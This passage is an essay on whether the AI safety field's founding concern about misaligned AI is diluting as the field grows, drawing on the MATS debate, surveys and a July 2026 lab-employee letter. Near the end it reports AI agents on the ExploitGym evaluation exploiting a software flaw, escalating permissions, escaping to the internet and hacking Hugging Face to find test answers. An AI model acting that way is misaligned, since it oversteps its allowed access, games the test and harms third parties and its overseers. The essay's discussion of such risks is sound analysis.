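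Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, made the best-known case for growing the field faster in a 2025 post. He argued that the field gives too much status to researchers and writers and too little to founders. In his view, an extra employee adds only the difference between their work and the next-best applicant's, while an organization might not exist without its founder. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he is a founder himself.

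The argument that followed was largely about Kidd's own programme, MATS. Kidd said that the standard of its participants had risen each time it ran. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and participants' scores on its measures of technical ability, including a coding test and mentors' ratings, had improved throughout. A critic replied that the typical participant had obviously become worse, and that half the participants in a recent round could not explain by the end why AI might threaten human existence.

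Both could be right, because a stricter coding test finds better programmers but doesn't measure what they believe. The critic added that a falling acceptance rate was part of the problem, since more competition for places attracts people who are good at being selected. A participant in both an early and a later programme judged the later group slightly weaker, with fewer outstanding people but also fewer hopeless ones. A few participants seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very worried, and a sizeable minority had apparently pre-ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

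Another reader suggested that the first programmes drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years but had had nowhere to apply. Once those people had taken part, later programmes had to recruit people who had only recently come across the subject. If so, the share of recruits who already hold the founding view falls as a field grows, even if nobody lowers the standard, and a model that fixes that share at 40% is too optimistic.

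### The comparison with frontier labs

Kidd pointed out that while safety groups worried about dilution, the frontier labs grew by a factor of two to three each year and seemed unconcerned. That rate is about right for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees in October 2024, and 10,473 people on LinkedIn listed it as their employer in July 2026, an average growth factor of 2.8 a year. Anthropic had 35 people in March 2022 and 5,567 on LinkedIn in July 2026, so it slightly more than tripled each year on average.

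Safety groups may not have been able to do the same without harm. One commenter objected that labs can recruit more easily partly because they have less need for recruits who share the mission. A company that sells a coding assistant can use an excellent engineer who has no opinion about extinction risk, but a small research group that must decide which dangers to study has more to lose from the same hire. Kidd answered that Anthropic does want people who share its mission, particularly on its safety teams, and has trouble finding them.

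Labs also find out sooner when growth goes wrong, because customers stop paying for a bad product. Safety non-profits, as another commenter put it, take their cues from funders, the labs and what is prestigious in the Bay Area. But the labs are not a reassuring example of what growth does to a mission. OpenAI's expansion succeeded commercially, but by Rosie Campbell's account the company talked less about AGI and safety as it grew.

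Kidd's opponents had an awkward example of their own, which showed that brief persuasion can change someone's career without giving the persuader much say over where it goes. A former helper at MIRI's recruiting workshops recalled trying to interest people in AI safety between 2018 and 2020. The most obvious success was a participant who had seemed indifferent but decided during their conversations to work on the problem. A few months later, the participant took a job making OpenAI's models more capable.

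Kidd wrote of making the field ten to a hundred times larger within eight years. Tenfold growth requires 33% a year, a rate the field may already have reached. Hundredfold growth requires 78% a year, and at that rate the model's long-run share of holders falls to 57%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the upper end of his range.

It also matters whether growth comes from hiring or from founding. A recruit joins people who may pass on the older view, but a new organization has its own sensitive period, when its founders imprint their views on it. Kidd thought that the sceptical, risk-averse people most alert to catastrophe seldom start companies. If he is right, making it easier to found organizations will bring in founders who are less worried than the field's average, and their groups may stay that way. One commenter wanted cautious founders because an AI safety group can do more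 damage than its investors stand to lose. Another noted that the best safety organizations came from people who wrote a great deal and developed their understanding of the problem while running them.

### Tractable problems and central ones

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a sharper complaint in a December 2024 post-mortem of the field. He compared most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. In his account, newcomers find the central problem too hard and switch to problems they can make progress on. Their results win them funding and students, while anyone still stuck on the central problem has nothing to show.

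A preference for work that succeeds would change a field even if every recruit arrived with the founders' view of the danger, whereas ordinary dilution requires some recruits to disagree with that view.

In the argument over MATS, a critic made the related accusation that the programme had removed nearly all the mentors who worked on real problems. Kidd replied that the decision concerned two people, that a committee including experts in their field had advised on it, and that he had offered to help both of them hire. The critic conceded not knowing the details and said they disagreed mostly with the field's priorities rather than with MATS in particular.

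Newcomers don't choose their problems alone. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a December 2026 post, Garg treats the projects offered by MATS and three similar programmes as the field's bets on what its next researchers should learn. Established mentors make those bets, so if newcomers drift towards easier problems, the mentors bear some of the responsibility.

There is also a case for working on the kinds of AI that can be studied now. Two of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research group FAR.AI in 2024, thought researchers should prepare for dangerous AI built like current language models, however likely that was, because nobody can study a system that doesn't exist. The interviewer compared this to a pedestrian who is more likely to die of heart disease but should still watch the truck coming towards him. Others argue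 that ordinary work on making models honest and well behaved gives researchers more time, since more reliable models can help with later research and developers get more chances to catch a scheming one.

Wentworth's argument would be stronger if concentrating on the central problem had worked. MIRI concentrated on it for years, with people who fully accepted the founding threat model, and its leaders eventually gave up hope in their main programme. This makes it hard to blame newcomers for the lack of a solution, though it doesn't prove that the central problem was the wrong target.

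### What surveys of safety researchers show

None of this settles whether the field's beliefs have changed. The gap between MIRI (0.8) and OpenAI (about 0.21) in Bensinger's 2021 survey mainly shows how much a survey's average depends on who answers. A sample with equal numbers from the two groups would average about 0.5. If only one respondent in ten came from MIRI, the average would fall to 0.27 without anyone changing their mind.

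*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024 with 17 people chosen for seniority and for variety of opinion and background. The interviewer asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how this would most likely happen. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some preferred accounts in which institutions decay or people gradually lose influence without any takeover. Four thought AI would improve extremely fast once it could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely.

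The interviewer had expected more agreement and concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might think. The numbers are minimums because not every subject came up in every conversation, so if seven people accepted a claim, the other ten did not necessarily reject it. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews left out the people most likely to hold the oldest version of the view.

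More recent surveys cover a wider population. The experts who ranked their concerns in the 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* were not a sample of safety researchers. Field's 2025 survey included a few safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship, which makes them a rough sample of recent entrants. They rejected the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated, but someone can reject it and still worry more about engineered viruses than about AI systems that disobey people.

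Neither Bensinger's survey nor the FAR.AI interviews compared early entrants with late ones or followed up with the same people later, and DeepMind's alignment team never reran its 2022 poll. Without such comparisons, a change in the average view could come from new people joining, people changing their minds, or a survey being sent to a different mailing list.

### The letter of July 2026

A later statement by frontier lab employees is a much larger but cruder measure of opinion. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" once AI research is automated. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of that research, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

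Reports differ on how many people signed because the list kept growing. A plain-text copy in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on launch day, 28 July, has 1,134 signatures, and a copy of the website from the next day has 1,171. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) gave 1,273 on 30 July, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 on 2 August. "More than 1,300" is therefore the better figure for the finished letter, and "more than 1,100" describes its first two days. Fortune printed both in September, the larger in its report on Jacob Coxon's resignation and the smaller a day later in Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

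The numbers of signatures look smaller as a share of staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures on the first evening by the number of people LinkedIn listed there.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
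| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

Google DeepMind's true share is probably lower, since some Google signatories work elsewhere in the company. The order of the three fits the idea that Anthropic has kept its founders' concern best. But Anthropic's chief executive and several other founders had signed, which makes signing easier for their employees.

### Whether the signatories had changed their minds

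Many of the letter's best-known signatories already held the founders' view, so their signatures don't show mainstream researchers moving towards it, which would be the opposite of what dilution predicts. Jan Leike, Evan Hubinger, Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna were worried about misaligned AI long before 2026. Josh Engels, Bilal Chughtai and Jacob Coxon also signed, and all three had resigned by the end of September.

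The more surprising names in akrolsmir's copy include a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic, several people who train OpenAI's new models, and a network engineer at Meta. Meta had 62 signatories on the first day, including the chief scientist of its AI division. Meta wasn't founded out of fear of AI, so they didn't inherit the concern from its founders. Several of them work in alignment or preparedness, so they may have brought it with them.

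Some signatories said events had surprised them, as one would expect of people who had learned something. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years measuring what AI systems can do, called the recent pace "a shock". Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder to find.

On 21 July, the week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, in which its agents had also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), even Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he later said that the rate of AI development might have to be paced. The letter doesn't mention the breach and could have been planned before it, but the breach may still have made people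 much more willing to sign.

The signatories' agreement is narrow. Mowshowitz, who strongly supported the letter, thought its wording deliberately let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk. Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed the sentence about losing control but complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the replacement of humanity. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that the published comments differ widely. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan would be better than panicking. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity has to slow down a "deadly race" in order to survive.

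So the signatories accept one step of the founding threat model, that AI which speeds up its own development could escape human control. It is unclear whether they also expect it to pursue its own aims and kill people. Dilution can also occur while the number of worried staff rises, because it concerns their share of the total. In the earlier example of a group that grew from 20 people to 160, the number who held the founding view quadrupled while their share fell by almost half. About 96% of the staff in Trask's count had not signed, although many of them may not have seen the letter, or may have agreed with it but feared for their jobs.

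Imitation could also have inflated the list. Lichtenberg describes "information cascades", in which people stop weighing their own evidence because so many others have already endorsed a belief. A colleague's name on a list is that kind of endorsement. But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous and had little to gain socially from signing.

This could be checked fairly easily, because the 867 people who signed under their own names mostly have public career histories. Someone could compare when they joined their companies with when their colleagues did. If early employees signed at a much higher rate, the letter would seem to reflect a founding view that survived among the people who had always held it. If recent recruits signed as often, either hiring or events must have spread the concern.

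Public interest in warnings about AI has also grown. Leike's resignation post in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's in 2026, which made much the same argument, drew more than 100 million. Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference to anger about data centres, which had little to do with misaligned AI. Still, people applying to AI companies now are far more likely than applicants in 2022 to have heard the founders' warning, and that should slow the dilution of the founders' views whatever the companies do.

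### What newcomers can correct

A fall in the share of believers, which the argument so far treats as a loss, would be a gain wherever the founders were wrong. When people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* described the movement's mistakes, they most often said that it had relied too much on theoretical arguments, been insular, and put people off with strange or extreme views. Several thought that it had helped the leading AI companies and so made the race worse. Others named too little independent thought, or a long neglect of government policy. They did not agree on a list of mistakes. One complaint was that some people had called for an unhelpful pause, though MIRI would count those calls among the few things the field got right.

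Newcomers can correct some of the founders' early views more easily than others. An engineer can run experiments to test claims that had rested only on arguments, and a former civil servant knows how laws get written. But neither is especially well placed to judge whether the founders were right to support an AI company in 2015.

The best example of specialists from another field improving a founding idea comes from computer security. Early accounts of AI risk often described a system escaping its makers' control but said little about how. Shane Legg's, for instance, left out most of the steps. Dawn Song, a professor at Berkeley who is now also a vice-president of AI research at Meta, came to the subject after years of work on computer security. Her comment on the July letter cites two evaluation projects, CyberGym and ExploitGym, which test whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in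 real software. These projects let researchers measure a step that the early accounts had left vague.

The Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI's models were attempting ExploitGym. The Decoder reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in software that stores copies of downloads, gained extra permissions, and reached a machine with internet access. They then guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. OpenAI thought the models had been extremely focused on finding a solution, which would explain the breach without any hatred of people or plan for world domination.

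This supports the founders' account in one respect, because a system pursued a narrow goal past the limits its makers had set, much as MIRI would predict. It also complicates that account, because the system was far from superintelligent and used ordinary software flaws that security engineers know how to find and fix. People who had read only the founding arguments might have waited for a much more capable system before checking for such flaws, and those who knew only about security might have fixed the flaws without asking why the models looked for them.
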